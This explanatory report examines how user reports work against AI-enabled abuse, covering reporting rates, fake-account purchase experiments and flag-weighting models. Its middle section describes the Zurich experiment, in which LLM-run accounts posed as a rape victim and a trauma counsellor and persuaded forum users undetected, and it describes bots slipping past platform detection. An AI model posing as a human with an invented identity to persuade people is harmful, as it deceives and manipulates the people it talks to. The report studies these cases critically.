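# User reports as a check on AI-enabled abuse, and why platforms underrespond

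## How a user report travels from button to decision

Almost every online service that carries users' posts or messages has a button for reporting them. A user report, or flag, is a complaint filed through this tool about a post, account, message or advertisement. Staff or software then check the item against the company's rules, and may remove it, suspend the account behind it or take no action. Platforms also look for violations themselves, mostly with software that scans what people upload. The industry calls this proactive detection.

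Users now have to use the same button to report AI-enabled abuse, meaning harassment, fraud, impersonation, sexual imagery or manipulation that people make or spread with AI. One form is the synthetic persona, an account or character that passes for a real person while AI produces its words, face or voice. An underresponse occurs when a platform receives a valid report of abuse and fails to act correctly on it in time to matter. Rejecting an invalid report is not an underresponse, and platforms receive a great many invalid reports.

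Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, asked companies how much they depend on these complaints. She wrote to 58 people with ties to more than 50 companies and organisations between April and June 2021, and analysed answers from 13 people at 11 of them. Their services ranged from WhatsApp to a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users, and all took reports from users. For each of 12 kinds of abuse, she asked whether automated content scanning, metadata analysis (of an account's age, say, or how fast it sends messages) or user reports were most useful for detecting it. Reports came first for nine kinds, including harassment, hate speech, disinformation and bots. Scanning was the clear first choice only for child sexual abuse imagery.

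Pfefferkorn's survey had only 13 respondents, many of whom she reached through professional contacts, so they do not represent the industry. Her questionnaire also did not define "most useful". Among the nine providers that scanned content, metadata ranked above user reports for detecting bots, the category closest to synthetic personas. She also found gaps in the reporting forms. Of the 12 providers with a reporting tool inside the service, only eight confirmed that users could report hate speech with it, and only six confirmed that they could report disinformation.

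By volume, user reports seem a minor source of removals. TikTok removed 85.8 million items in the last quarter of 2021, nearly 5% of them because of user reports, and for Instagram the share was about 6.6% of 43.8 million, according to Research Live's *One in six young people flag harmful content online*. These shares count only what a platform removed, so they leave out abuse that both software and users missed. Software works best on items that can be judged without knowing the people involved. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes bullying as so personal that technology has more trouble finding it, so the company also relies on people to report it. Meta's dependence on users has since grown. It changed its enforcement in early 2025 to reduce mistaken removals, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) acknowledged that, across a range of policy areas, it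 had found a smaller share of violating content before a user reported it.

### Where reports get lost

User reporting has six stages. Somebody has to see the abusive item, recognise it as abuse and file a report. The platform then triages the report, mostly with software that closes some reports at once, decides others automatically and sends the rest to a human reviewer. After the decision, the platform may or may not tell the reporter the outcome. AI changes the recognition stage most, because someone chatting with a synthetic persona may never find out that it was synthetic, whereas an insult is obvious to the person reading it.

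Losses at these stages multiply. In an invented example, people see 10,000 abusive items, recognise 30% of them as abuse (3,000), and report 10% of those (300). The platform acts on 25% of the reports, so it removes 75 items, or 0.75% of the abuse. If it acted on every report, it would remove 300 items and 9,700 would stay up. Most of the loss in this example happens before the company receives a report, although the company designs the reporting form and so affects how many people use it.

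The example treats each item as if it had one viewer. A public post may have thousands, and it needs only one of them to report it. Suppose that each of *n* viewers reports an item with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each viewer has a 1-in-500 chance of reporting a post (*q* = 0.002), a post with 1,000 viewers has about an 86% chance of being reported. The chance falls to about 10% with 50 viewers and 0.2% with one. Even on the popular post, the report tends to come late, because the first person to report a post is, on average, its 500th viewer.

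Assuming that viewers report independently is generous for AI-made material, because a fake that fools one viewer will probably fool the next. Suppose that half of all fakes fool everybody and that each viewer of the other half reports with probability 0.004. The average probability is still 0.002, but the chance that a fake with 1,000 viewers draws a report drops from 86% to about 49%, because the fakes that fool everybody draw no reports however large their audience.

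Reporting works least well against abuse sent privately to one person. Only the recipient sees it, and if the sender is a synthetic persona, the only person who could report it is the one being deceived. Much of the abuse in question is sent this way. An internal Instagram survey from the summer of 2021, later a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024), asked users where on the app their bad experiences had happened. Of those who had heard from an account that seemed fake, 73.1% named direct messages or chat, as did 68.6% of those who had received unwanted sexual advances. Strangers sent 93.8% of the advances. On a service with end-to-end encryption, the company cannot read messages at will, as Pfefferkorn points out, so it learns what a message contained only if somebody in the conversation passes it on.

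### How many people report

The best-known figures come from Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's engineering work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram for two years. On 5 October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days (Bejar, 2021, *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences*). Of those users, 1% reported it, and 2% of those who reported saw the content taken down. Per million users, that is 510,000 who had a bad or harmful experience, 5,100 who reported it and about 100 who saw the content removed. Bejar repeated the figures to a US Senate subcommittee two years later.

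People often take these numbers as a measure of how badly Instagram treats reports, and they support that reading less well than it seems. The 51% matches the result of Instagram's 2021 survey, in which 51.6% of respondents had met at least one of the issues put to them. Those issues included bullying and unwanted advances, but also too many advertisements, too many political posts and an app that crashed. No moderator could remove most of that. (The survey also erred in the other direction, since each person answered questions about only five of the 22 issues.)

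The 2% has a similar weakness. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), Bejar told the senators that in his earlier years at Facebook, well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically violate company policy. If the share was similar at Instagram in 2021, most of the rejected reports were invalid under the rules, and rejecting them was not an underresponse. Bejar doubted that more content review would help and wanted Instagram to find out what was hurting people, whether or not a policy covered it. His 16-year-old daughter, for example, had posted about cars and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen", which upset her deeply but did not come close to breaking a rule. His figures are therefore good evidence that few people report, but rather poor evidence about how the company judged the reports it received.

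Reporting is also rare by other measures, though they count different things. Bluesky, a social network with 41.4 million users at the end of 2025, received 9.97 million reports that year. They came from 1.24 million people, about 3% of its users, who filed an average of about eight reports each (Bluesky, 2026). Users marked only about 2,000 reports as being about deepfakes and 14,680 as being about impersonation, but Bluesky introduced its detailed categories during the year, so these counts are probably low.

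Surveys produce much higher reporting rates. In the United Kingdom, two in ten internet users told Ofcom, the communications regulator, that they had reported the last potentially harmful content they came across. Ofcom's *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* (2023) then tested behaviour directly. A representative sample of adults who use video platforms browsed six clips, half of them potentially harmful, on a mock platform. When the reporting option was behind a three-dot menu, where many real services keep it, 2% of participants reported anything. The figure was 6% with a visible flag on the main bar, and 22% when those who had disliked or commented on a clip also saw a prompt to report, and the reports were no less accurate.

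Up to 27% of participants clicked "dislike" on the harmful clips, so many objected to what they saw but did not report it. Ofcom cautions that the experiment may overstate the effect, because participants may have felt the experimenters expected them to report, and a prompt that appears every day will lose some of its force. Still, the design of the page, which the platform controls, made an elevenfold difference in reporting.

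The reasons people give for not reporting only partly fit this picture. Among younger users in the British research that Research Live describes, 29% saw no need to do anything, 21% thought a report would make no difference and 12% did not know what to do or whom to tell. In an earlier Ofcom trial, cited in Ofcom's *Boosting safety online microtutorials*, 35% of those who did not report named not knowing how as a barrier. This barrier seems easy to lower, since all three short tutorials in Ofcom's *Boosting users' safety online* (2023) increased reporting. Many people also have quicker options than reporting. In Instagram's survey, the most common response was to block or mute the account, followed by closing the app. Blocking stops the sender from contacting that person but not others.

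### What a flag can express

Someone who does press the button can tell the platform very little. In *What is a flag for?*, Crawford and Gillespie (2014) compared the reporting tools of the time and argued that flags offer only a thin vocabulary of complaint. Vine, a short-video service, had a single click and no way to give a reason. YouTube had menus, sub-menus, a field for the time in the video and 500 characters for details. Even so, users had little room to convey how serious the matter was or what lay behind it, and could not dispute the rule itself or mark a video as troubling but worth keeping. In one of the paper's cases, a Facebook user posted a still of two men kissing, from the British soap *EastEnders*. Several people flagged it as graphic sexual content and Facebook removed it, then restored it and apologised after a public row. The flags gave Facebook only a category and a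 count, neither of which could show that people were objecting to a kiss because it was between two men.

Crawford and Gillespie also argue that platforms benefit from flags. Users supply free labour as what they call "a volunteer corps of regulators", and their flags help companies justify decisions. A company that removes a contested post can point to the users who objected, and one that keeps it up can just as easily claim to be applying its community's standards. The button also helps to show governments that the industry regulates itself. Crawford and Gillespie rely on the design of the forms and on public statements, so they cannot establish what executives intended. But they do identify an awkward incentive, because a reporting tool is of some use to a company even if the company does little with the reports.

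Reporting menus have grown since then. In 2025, Bluesky went from six reasons for a report to 39, which it uses to send each report to a team that specialises in, for instance, fraud or harassment. But more choices help only if one of them matches what happened to the person. Bejar told the Senate that in September 2023, as far as he or the teenagers he knew could tell, a minor on Instagram still could not flag a conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances.

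Before 2015, Bejar's group at Facebook had rebuilt the reporting form for 13- and 14-year-olds. According to slides among his documents, the word "report" suggested authority and trouble to the children, who preferred "This post is a problem". The new form asked what had happened and how it felt, and then offered things to do. The share of children who completed the form after opening it rose from 11% to 82%. Among those who completed a report about a more extreme incident, 43% turned to a trusted adult, compared with 19% with the old form. The later version also covered more kinds of problem, so the wording doesn't explain all of the improvement. Facebook also had fewer reports to review once teenagers could say that somebody was merely being annoying.

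### After the button

Companies receive far more reports than their staff could read in order of arrival. Crawford and Gillespie describe a process in which algorithms rank flags by how bad the content seems and by the complainant's likely motive, and human reviewers may then approve, deny or escalate them. YouTube immediately reviewed flags for sexual content involving minors, while flags for drug abuse could wait. At Bluesky, a human moderator reviews reports and orders them by severity and patterns of behaviour; further reports about the same post do not speed up the review. Meta is giving more of the work to software, and wrote in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had begun to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement.

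Users see hardly any of this process. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people who had flagged something within the past month. They favoured applicants from marginalised groups, who face more abuse. Sixteen participants were Black, and 18 lived in the United States. Some were sure that machines made every decision. Others thought staff investigated each post, and one thought humans only checked the quality of automated decisions. Several assumed a post had been removed when it disappeared from their own feed. Many believed that more flags make removal more likely, and one man "liked" offensive posts so that they would spread, attract more flags and be reviewed faster. On a platform that ranks reports as Bluesky does, this would have spread the abuse without speeding up the review.

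More than half of the 25 people thought that every user has a duty to flag, and some called it a right. Platforms wore them down by promising to get back to them and not doing so, or by thanking them and leaving the post up for weeks. Choosing among categories that did not fit also took effort, especially for people who had to flag often because they were queer, Black or female. A few feared retaliation, and one woman had received insults by private message from the owner of an account she had flagged. Several came to flag only what they expected the platform to remove. One thought a post accusing a sexual assault victim of lying should be removed, but did not flag it because she assumed Twitter would treat it as opinion.

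*Shouting into the Void*, a report by PEN America and the technology nonprofit Meedan, describes similar problems for writers and journalists. The two organisations interviewed nearly two dozen writers, creators and experts and went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Twitter and TikTok. They found that the process took many steps and left little room for context, so a moderator might see one message without knowing it was part of a campaign. Few systems took account of coordinated harassment, and targets had to report dozens or even hundreds of messages one at a time. Platforms did not always tell users the outcome. One researcher learned that Instagram had suspended her harasser only by checking the harasser's page. YouTube kept a history of the videos a user had reported but left out reported comments, while its dashboard for copyright complaints showed the kind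 of information that PEN America wanted for abuse reports.

Neither set of interviews can show how many people give up on reporting. Zhang and colleagues spoke only to people who still flagged, and PEN America sought out people with experience of abuse or expertise in it. In the British survey, a fifth of the young people expected a report to make no difference, which suggests that the loss is more than anecdotal. A platform that doesn't answer reporters therefore risks making them less likely to report the next item. If *q* fell by half, from 0.002 to 0.001, the chance that a post with 1,000 viewers draws even one report would fall from 86% to 63%, and for a post with 50 viewers, to about 5%.

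## AI personas and fake accounts: who notices them and what reporting them does

Users have to suspect that an AI persona is not a real person before they report it as fake. Some researchers have tested whether users do by placing AI accounts among people who did not know about them. Others have tested what reporting does by buying or creating fake accounts, reporting them, and counting how many stayed online.

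### The Zurich experiment

The best-documented test of whether readers notice AI personas took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used 34 accounts to answer such posts with comments written by large language models, without telling anyone on the forum. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed a public archive containing 1,532 of the comments.

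The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models received only the post. For a personalised one, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. Each time, the system drafted 16 replies and a model chose one through a knockout tournament. A member of the team read each comment to make sure it was not harmful.

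Many of the comments came with an invented life. According to the forum's moderators, whose statement survives as the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found a first-person claim to some identity in 43% of the archived comments. (A language model did the coding, and the two authors found no systematic errors in a sample of 100 cases.)

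Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time (95% confidence interval 13% to 25%), generic replies 17% (12% to 23%), the fine-tuned model's replies 9% and human replies 3%. The results for personalised and generic replies are nearly the same, so tailoring replies to guesses about the poster added almost nothing.

These rates probably overstate how persuasive the AI was. The team had commented on 1,061 posts but excluded the 583 that were later deleted, and it compared the AI's replies with ordinary replies from forum members, including ones that took no effort. The Decoder's totals work out to 7.7 deltas per 100 comments, which is still well above 3%, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) adds that the study did not control for other bots on the forum, so some of the users the AI accounts persuaded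 may have been bots.

These doubts make little difference to whether readers recognized the accounts as AI. People who award a delta have read a comment closely enough for it to change their minds. The accounts also gathered more than 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, from the votes of ordinary readers, which made them look like good members of the forum.

### What readers missed and Reddit removed

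According to the draft, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The moderators' statement is consistent with this, as it mentions no tip from a member before the researchers told them about the experiment. The researchers wrote to them on 17 March 2025 as a disclosure step in the study, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April.

If none of 1,061 comments drew a public suspicion, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, because the upper 95% bound is roughly three divided by the number of comments. That bound assumes the comments were independent, but they came from only 34 accounts. Some readers may also have had doubts that the researchers missed, since the researchers could read public replies but not reports to moderators, and they wrote the draft before the experiment had ended. The forum's rules may have kept people quiet too. When the moderators announced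 the affair, they had to reassure members that Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts there. Even if a few readers guessed, nothing they said or filed brought the experiment to light in four months.

Reddit itself did better. By Alpert and Adams's count, it had already removed 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) for violating its terms of service when the researchers gave the moderators lists of the removed and active accounts. The moderators named the 13 that remained. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company had detected many of the accounts but had not known about the experiment until afterwards, so it had evidently recognised accounts as fake without discovering their purpose.

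Alpert and Adams found the order of events unclear and ask why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain before banning the accounts. According to the moderators' statement, which partly resolves this, Reddit had removed some accounts before the researchers drew up their lists and before the moderators asked it to remove any. User reports may have played some part in those removals, but the moderators don't mention any. It is also unclear how many comments the 21 accounts had posted before Reddit acted, so removing 62% of the accounts may not have stopped 62% of the deception.

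A company can look for patterns that appear only across hundreds of comments, which no single reader can see. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 75% of the archived comments appealed to outside sources such as studies or laws, and that 93% disagreed with the poster or corrected them. Earlier studies had found far lower rates among people arguing on the same forum, although Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the comments with human replies in the same threads. Someone who reads just one of these comments sees a well-informed opponent.

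After the disclosure, the moderators left the comments up for members to read and asked them not to report any, since the moderators already knew that every one broke the rules. Reddit then banned the remaining accounts. The moderators also complained to the university, partly because the researchers had switched from values-based arguments, which the ethics commission had authorised, to personalised ones without consulting it again. The commission formally warned the lead researcher, but it considered the study's risks minimal and said it had no legal power to prevent publication.

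Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit announced legal demands and that the researchers decided not to publish. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules in full, but that this advice was not binding.

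### How well people tell AI from humans

Nobody had told the forum's readers to look out for AI. But even people who know that bots are present spot them only slightly more reliably than by guessing, and in some tests they do worse.

In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) set up discussions between 36 people and 30 bots at the University of Notre Dame, on a copy of the social network Mastodon. The bots used ten personas on each of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. The human participants did not know how many of the other users were bots. They correctly judged whether another user was a person or a bot 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

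A larger survey from the same university also found that people were right 42% of the time. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed 1,095 people, most of them born in the United States, two threads from the earlier experiment. Each thread had five replies, and participants ticked those they thought a bot had written. They also felt less comfortable reading the posts they thought were a bot's.

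The second result supports the first less than it appears to, because both groups judged material from the same discussions. The humans in those discussions had also been given personas to act out, in the same format as the bots' prompts, which may well have made them sound artificial. This could explain why the scores fell below chance, and it makes 42% a poor estimate for ordinary social media. The bots also ran on models from 2023, which were weaker than today's.

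In later studies, people did slightly better than chance. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) compared human discussions with ones generated by language models, and failed to identify the human discussion in 39% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Discussions generated by Llama 3 70B fooled more people than those generated by GPT-4o. Longer conversations improved accuracy only up to eight comments. Many participants said that the generated discussions were too polite and formal and contained no slang.

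*The Collective Turing Test* measured how well people can spot AI when they are trying to. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) comes closer to normal reading, because its posts carried no labels. Participants detected AI only slightly better than chance, and they rated human-written and AI-altered posts as equally trustworthy. Almost all of them (96%) said they judged posts by content, which the AI had largely left intact. Those who said they considered whether a post "sounded like AI" gave the altered posts lower ratings, but this seldom made a difference because detection was so poor. The paper's explanation is that people have little reason to ask who wrote an unlabelled post. The posts began as human writing, though, so the results are weaker evidence about personas invented from scratch.

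*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reports a more hopeful finding for groups, based on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people post media and ask others whether AI made it. A group can succeed even if most of its members would fail alone, because it needs only a few people to notice something and tell the rest. But according to the study, Reddit comments may not be independent judgements, since people see what others have already written. The forum's members had also come there to ask whether something was AI-generated, which nobody was asking on r/changemyview.

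### Why more reporting would not have helped

The chance *q* that a viewer reports an item is *r* × *f*, where *r* is the chance that the viewer recognises the abuse and *f* is the chance that a viewer who recognises it files a report. A better reporting form raises only *f*, so it makes no difference if *r* is zero. Suppose a synthetic persona's comment has 50 readers, each with a 1-in-100 chance of recognising it. If *f* rose from 2% to 22%, as the reporting rate did in Ofcom's experiment, the chance of at least one report would rise from 1% to about 10%.

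If platforms instead urged people to report whatever they suspect, even a modest error rate would produce mainly false accusations, because most comments come from humans. In a forum where AI accounts write 5% of the comments, suppose readers correctly classify 61% of both AI and human comments, about the level in *The Collective Turing Test*. If they reported every comment they thought was AI, they would correctly report 3.05% of all comments and wrongly report 37.05%. The precision of their reports, the share that concern real violations, would be 7.6%. At the 42% accuracy of the Notre Dame studies, it would be 3.7%, lower than the 5% expected from picking comments at random.

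Real readers would report only their stronger suspicions, which may be more accurate than the average guess. A platform could also wait until several people had independently reported the same account. Still, it has good reason not to suspend someone over a single report.

### Reporting accounts that are certainly fake

Since 2019, researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga have run experiments in which they publish posts and buy likes, comments, shares and followers from commercial sellers. Any account that delivers the order is fake, so the researchers know that a report against it is valid without having to work out whether the account is real.

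The latest round ran from September to November 2025 (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*). The researchers bought engagement for 126 posts on seven platforms and identified 30,011 fake accounts. Five weeks after the purchase, they counted how many the platforms had removed. They then reported a sample of the fake accounts and checked again five days later. The table compares the results with those for reported accounts in the previous round (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*). VKontakte is a Russian social network.

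| Platform | Share of accounts removed in the five weeks before reporting, 2025 | Share of reported accounts removed within five days, 2025 | Share of reported accounts removed within five days, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 2% | 3.3% |
| X | 82% | 2.5% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| YouTube | 55% | between 2.5% and 25% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Bluesky | 55% | between 2.5% and 25% | not tested |
| Facebook | 39% | nearly 25% | 6% |
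| Instagram | 22% | between 2.5% and 25% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| TikTok | 4% | between 2.5% and 25% | 0.7% |

(The summary of the 2026 edition puts X's own removals at about half, but the average of 50.4% that it gives for the seven platforms works only with the 82% from the main text.)

Platforms' own detection has improved much. In 2024 they removed an average of 15% of the fake accounts within four weeks. Their response to reports has also improved, though from a very low base. According to NATO StratCom COE, more than 95% of the accounts reported in the first round, in 2019, were still active three weeks later. Even in 2025, no platform removed more than a quarter of the accounts the team reported. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that platforms rely more on internal detection than on user reports to remove fake accounts.

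The response rates in the table cannot be used to rank the platforms, or to conclude that X and VKontakte ignore their users, because they describe different populations of accounts. The team could report only accounts that still existed. On X, those were the 18% that had got past the company's systems for five weeks, and they were presumably harder to identify than the rest. On TikTok, nearly every account was still there, including the obvious ones.

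The experiment also did not compare reported accounts with similar unreported ones, so some of the removals might have happened anyway. If Facebook had removed accounts at a steady pace, its 39% over five weeks would amount to roughly 7% of the surviving accounts every five days. It removed nearly 25% of the reported ones, so the reports probably did some good. The same calculation for X gives about 22% every five days, but only 2.5% of the reported accounts disappeared. X had evidently slowed down by then, after removing the accounts it could identify, and user reports seem to have done almost nothing to make it recheck the rest.

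All of this counts as underresponse, since the reports were valid and most of the accounts stayed up. But a moderator might have found the decision harder than the researchers did. The researchers knew an account was fake because it came with an order they had paid for. A moderator would have seen a profile with some likes and reposts, and the usual reporting form has no good way to submit proof of the purchase.

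Accounts that survive the first few days can last a long time. In 2024 the centre rechecked the accounts it had reported in its 2022 study. On X, 11.3% were still active, compared with 54% to 67% on VKontakte, Facebook and Instagram, and 82% to 95% on YouTube and TikTok. Deleting a fake account also does not always remove its activity. In 2025 VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts, but 70% of the activity the centre had bought there was still visible after four weeks.

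Who makes a report, and by what route, may matter more than the report button. At the end of the latest experiment, the centre contacted the platforms, and only TikTok engaged with the findings. When the team gave it a sample of the manipulated posts, TikTok removed the fake activity from those posts and left it on the others. Democracy Reporting International, a group that monitors elections online, identified 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated political parties or candidates in five elections in 2024 and 2025. TikTok removed 78.9% of them after the group reported them. An account that impersonates a known party is easier to check than one that sells likes, so this result is only loosely comparable with the centre's. Still, the removals show that TikTok can act on most reports from a source it takes seriously.

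The accounts in the NATO series were mostly spam bots, and the next generation will be harder to report. In the 2026 edition, an analysis by the security company Cyabra found newer fake accounts that use AI-generated text and images to join existing conversations. Like the Zurich personas, these accounts go unnoticed, and anybody can buy them.

The test in *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) involved no reports, although it is sometimes grouped with the NATO experiments. The team, also based largely at Notre Dame, ran automated accounts on eight platforms and checked until 31 July 2024 whether anyone flagged or removed their AI-generated posts. X, LinkedIn, Mastodon and Reddit took no action. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth stayed up. The Instagram suspensions also cut off access to Threads, which depends on an Instagram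 account. TikTok did not label the team's video as AI-generated.

Radivojevic and colleagues conclude that all eight platforms failed to detect and prevent their bots. That conclusion is somewhat unfair to Meta, which had suspended six accounts. The bots also gave the platforms little to detect, since for ethical reasons they contacted nobody and posted little more than the word "test". On Reddit they posted in the team's own private forum, where the posts broke no rule. The study is fair evidence that a quiet automated account can stay on a platform that bans automation, but it doesn't show what would have happened if someone had complained.

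### Where to file a complaint about undisclosed AI

A user who suspects a synthetic persona has to pick a category for the report. For *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected policies, help pages and announcements from 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. They found explicit rules about AI-generated content on 27 of them. Fourteen had rules on disclosing it, though two of those only encouraged disclosure.

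Hardly any of these platforms asked users to help enforce disclosure. TikTok was the only one to mention reports about undisclosed AI content, and it told users to file them under "Deepfakes, synthetic media, and manipulated media", the same category it uses for misinformation and harmful deepfakes. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, bans AI-generated answers and asks users to report them as plagiarism. Medium, a publishing platform, limits how widely it distributes AI-written articles, but tells readers who find one in their recommendations that they don't need to report it and can click "Show less" instead.

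The disclosure rules also don't usually cover a persona that only writes, such as an imaginary trauma counsellor who posts comments. Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Vimeo require users to disclose AI content that looks realistic enough to mislead, but such rules mostly cover images, audio and video.

That leaves the older report categories, such as spam and impersonation. Impersonation fits best when the account copies a real person, who can complain and prove their identity, but nobody can do that for an invented one. One of the r/changemyview moderators argued to Retraction Watch that the Zurich accounts broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation because they had claimed to be a Black man and a survivor of sexual assault. That reading is reasonable, but a user would have to think of it when choosing a category from the report menu.

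Gao and colleagues studied what platforms publish rather than their reporting menus, so they may have missed options that no help page describes. Software that detects AI-written text is still unreliable and may lead to unjust penalties, which they suggest could be why Medium and the review site Yelp rely more on limiting the reach of such text than on finding and removing all of it. A new reporting option would add users' guesses, which are not much more accurate than the software's.

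The option would not have exposed the Zurich accounts either. The forum's Rule 5 already banned undisclosed AI, and members could report comments that broke it.

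## False, coordinated and machine-written reports

Platforms have a strong reason for not acting on every report: many reports are wrong, and some are attacks on the person reported.

### How many reports lead to action

Platforms' published rates of action on user reports vary widely. Reddit's *Transparency Report 2021* lists 31.3 million user reports that year, 6% of which led staff to act. The rest were duplicates, or concerned content that Reddit had already dealt with or that broke no rule. For the second half of 2025, Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 22.1 million reports made inside Snapchat, its messaging app, and 6.9 million enforcement actions in response, about 31% of the number of reports. In Saudi Arabia, the social app Jodel (2026) took action 475,876 times on 675,077 reports of discrimination and violence, about 70%.

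The ratio of Snap's actions to reports varied widely by category. It was about half for sexual content and for drugs, but only 14% for harassment. For impersonation, the category usually used for reporting a fake person, Snap received 728,514 reports and took 2,626 actions, or 0.4%.

A platform can act on a low share of reports because the reports are poor, its review is poor, or both. If it never acts on invalid reports, the share it acts on equals the share that are valid multiplied by the share of valid reports it acts on. Snap's 0.4% is consistent with nearly every impersonation report being wrong and Snap judging them all correctly. It is also consistent with half the reports being valid and Snap missing about 99% of those. In the NATO centre's experiments, most valid reports led to no action, which shows that poor review is a real possibility, at least on platforms other than Snap.

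Poor reports are also a problem. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets child sexual abuse imagery taken down, has analysts check every report by hand. According to its *Where Our Reports Come From*, the analysts could act on 15% of the 153,485 reports that came from outside the charity in 2025, or 25% counting correct reports of pages it already knew about. Many of the others led to a page that no longer showed anything, or to adult performers made up to look much younger. The charity applies a legal test stricter than most platforms' rules, so these percentages are probably lower than they would be for reports in general.

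Reports from people who know the situation are more reliable. The charity acted on 61% of the 2,078 reports that came through its services for children reporting images of themselves. When Reddit let forum moderators report organised interference in their own forums, it found 59% of 699 reports actionable. Ordinary users can be reliable too. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that content reported on Yahoo Answers was very likely to break the rules, although it also notes that the site did not penalise false reports.

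### What one flag is worth

Even careful users will file mostly false reports if violations are rare. Suppose one item in 1,000 breaks the rules, and a viewer flags a violating item with probability 2% and an innocent one with probability 0.01%. Among a million items with one viewer each, 1,000 are violations and draw 20 flags. The 999,000 innocent items draw about 100. So about 17% of flagged items (20 of 120) are violations.

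Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to extend. Each flag multiplies the odds of a violation by the ratio of the two flagging probabilities, here 0.02 / 0.0001 = 200:

odds after the flag = odds before × 200

The odds start at 1 to 999. One flag raises them to about 1 to 5, a probability of 17%, and a second, independent flag raises them to about 40 to 1, or 98%.

In this example, five out of six flagged items are innocent, but a flagged item is still 167 times as likely to be a violation as a randomly chosen one. A platform that ignores reports because most are wrong therefore discards good evidence. Snap's figures also suggest that reports are informative, since 31% of them lead to action, while only about one in 10,000 views on Snapchat is of violating content. The comparison is loose because people also report accounts, and the views cover only Snaps and Stories.

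The second flag raises the probability so much only because it is independent of the first. If the second person flags the item because the first asked them to, they would have done so whether or not it broke a rule, so the ratio for that flag is 1 and the probability stays at 17%. If a campaign would have targeted the item in any case, the first flag adds no evidence either, and the probability stays at 0.1% however many people join in. A system that treats the flags as independent would put the probability at 99.99% after three.

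The number of viewers who don't flag an item is also evidence. With 1,000 viewers, a violating item in this example should draw about 20 flags, so one with only two is almost certainly innocent. A simple threshold of two flags would wrongly catch many popular posts. But a lack of flags is weak evidence when a synthetic persona is good enough to fool everybody.

### Campaigns of false reports

Governments' supporters have used mass reporting against critics. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members had filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. Some members set up fake accounts in a target's name, then reported the real account as the impostor. A moderator comparing the two profiles might well have had trouble telling which was the copy.

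The text of a report rarely reveals such a campaign. *Sandi* (2024), a proposal for scoring senders by their recipients' complaints, gives the example of a company whose messages are all reported by a competitor's employees. It concludes that all reputation systems are vulnerable to this, because false reports look the same as valid ones. A platform therefore has to look at who is reporting, and whether they tend to report the same people at the same time. It can also give repeated reports no extra priority, as Bluesky does, so that an attacker gains little by recruiting more people.

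### Weighting reporters by their record

Another defence is to trust people according to how often they have been right. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version, an algorithm called Detective that chooses which news stories to send to a fact-checker. It estimates how likely each user is to flag a fake story and how likely they are to leave a genuine one alone. Everybody starts with the same assumed values. Whenever the fact-checker gives a verdict, the algorithm compares it with what each user did and updates their values by Bayes' rule. It then ranks stories by the probability that they are fake, multiplied by the number of people who have yet to see them.

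Detective draws a plausible value for each user's accuracy at random from the range that the evidence allows, instead of using its best estimate. As a result, it sometimes follows a little-known user and learns how accurate they are. Tschiatschek and colleagues proved that if an algorithm relies on best estimates and has already identified one user who is slightly better than chance, it can follow that user forever and never learn that another is perfect.

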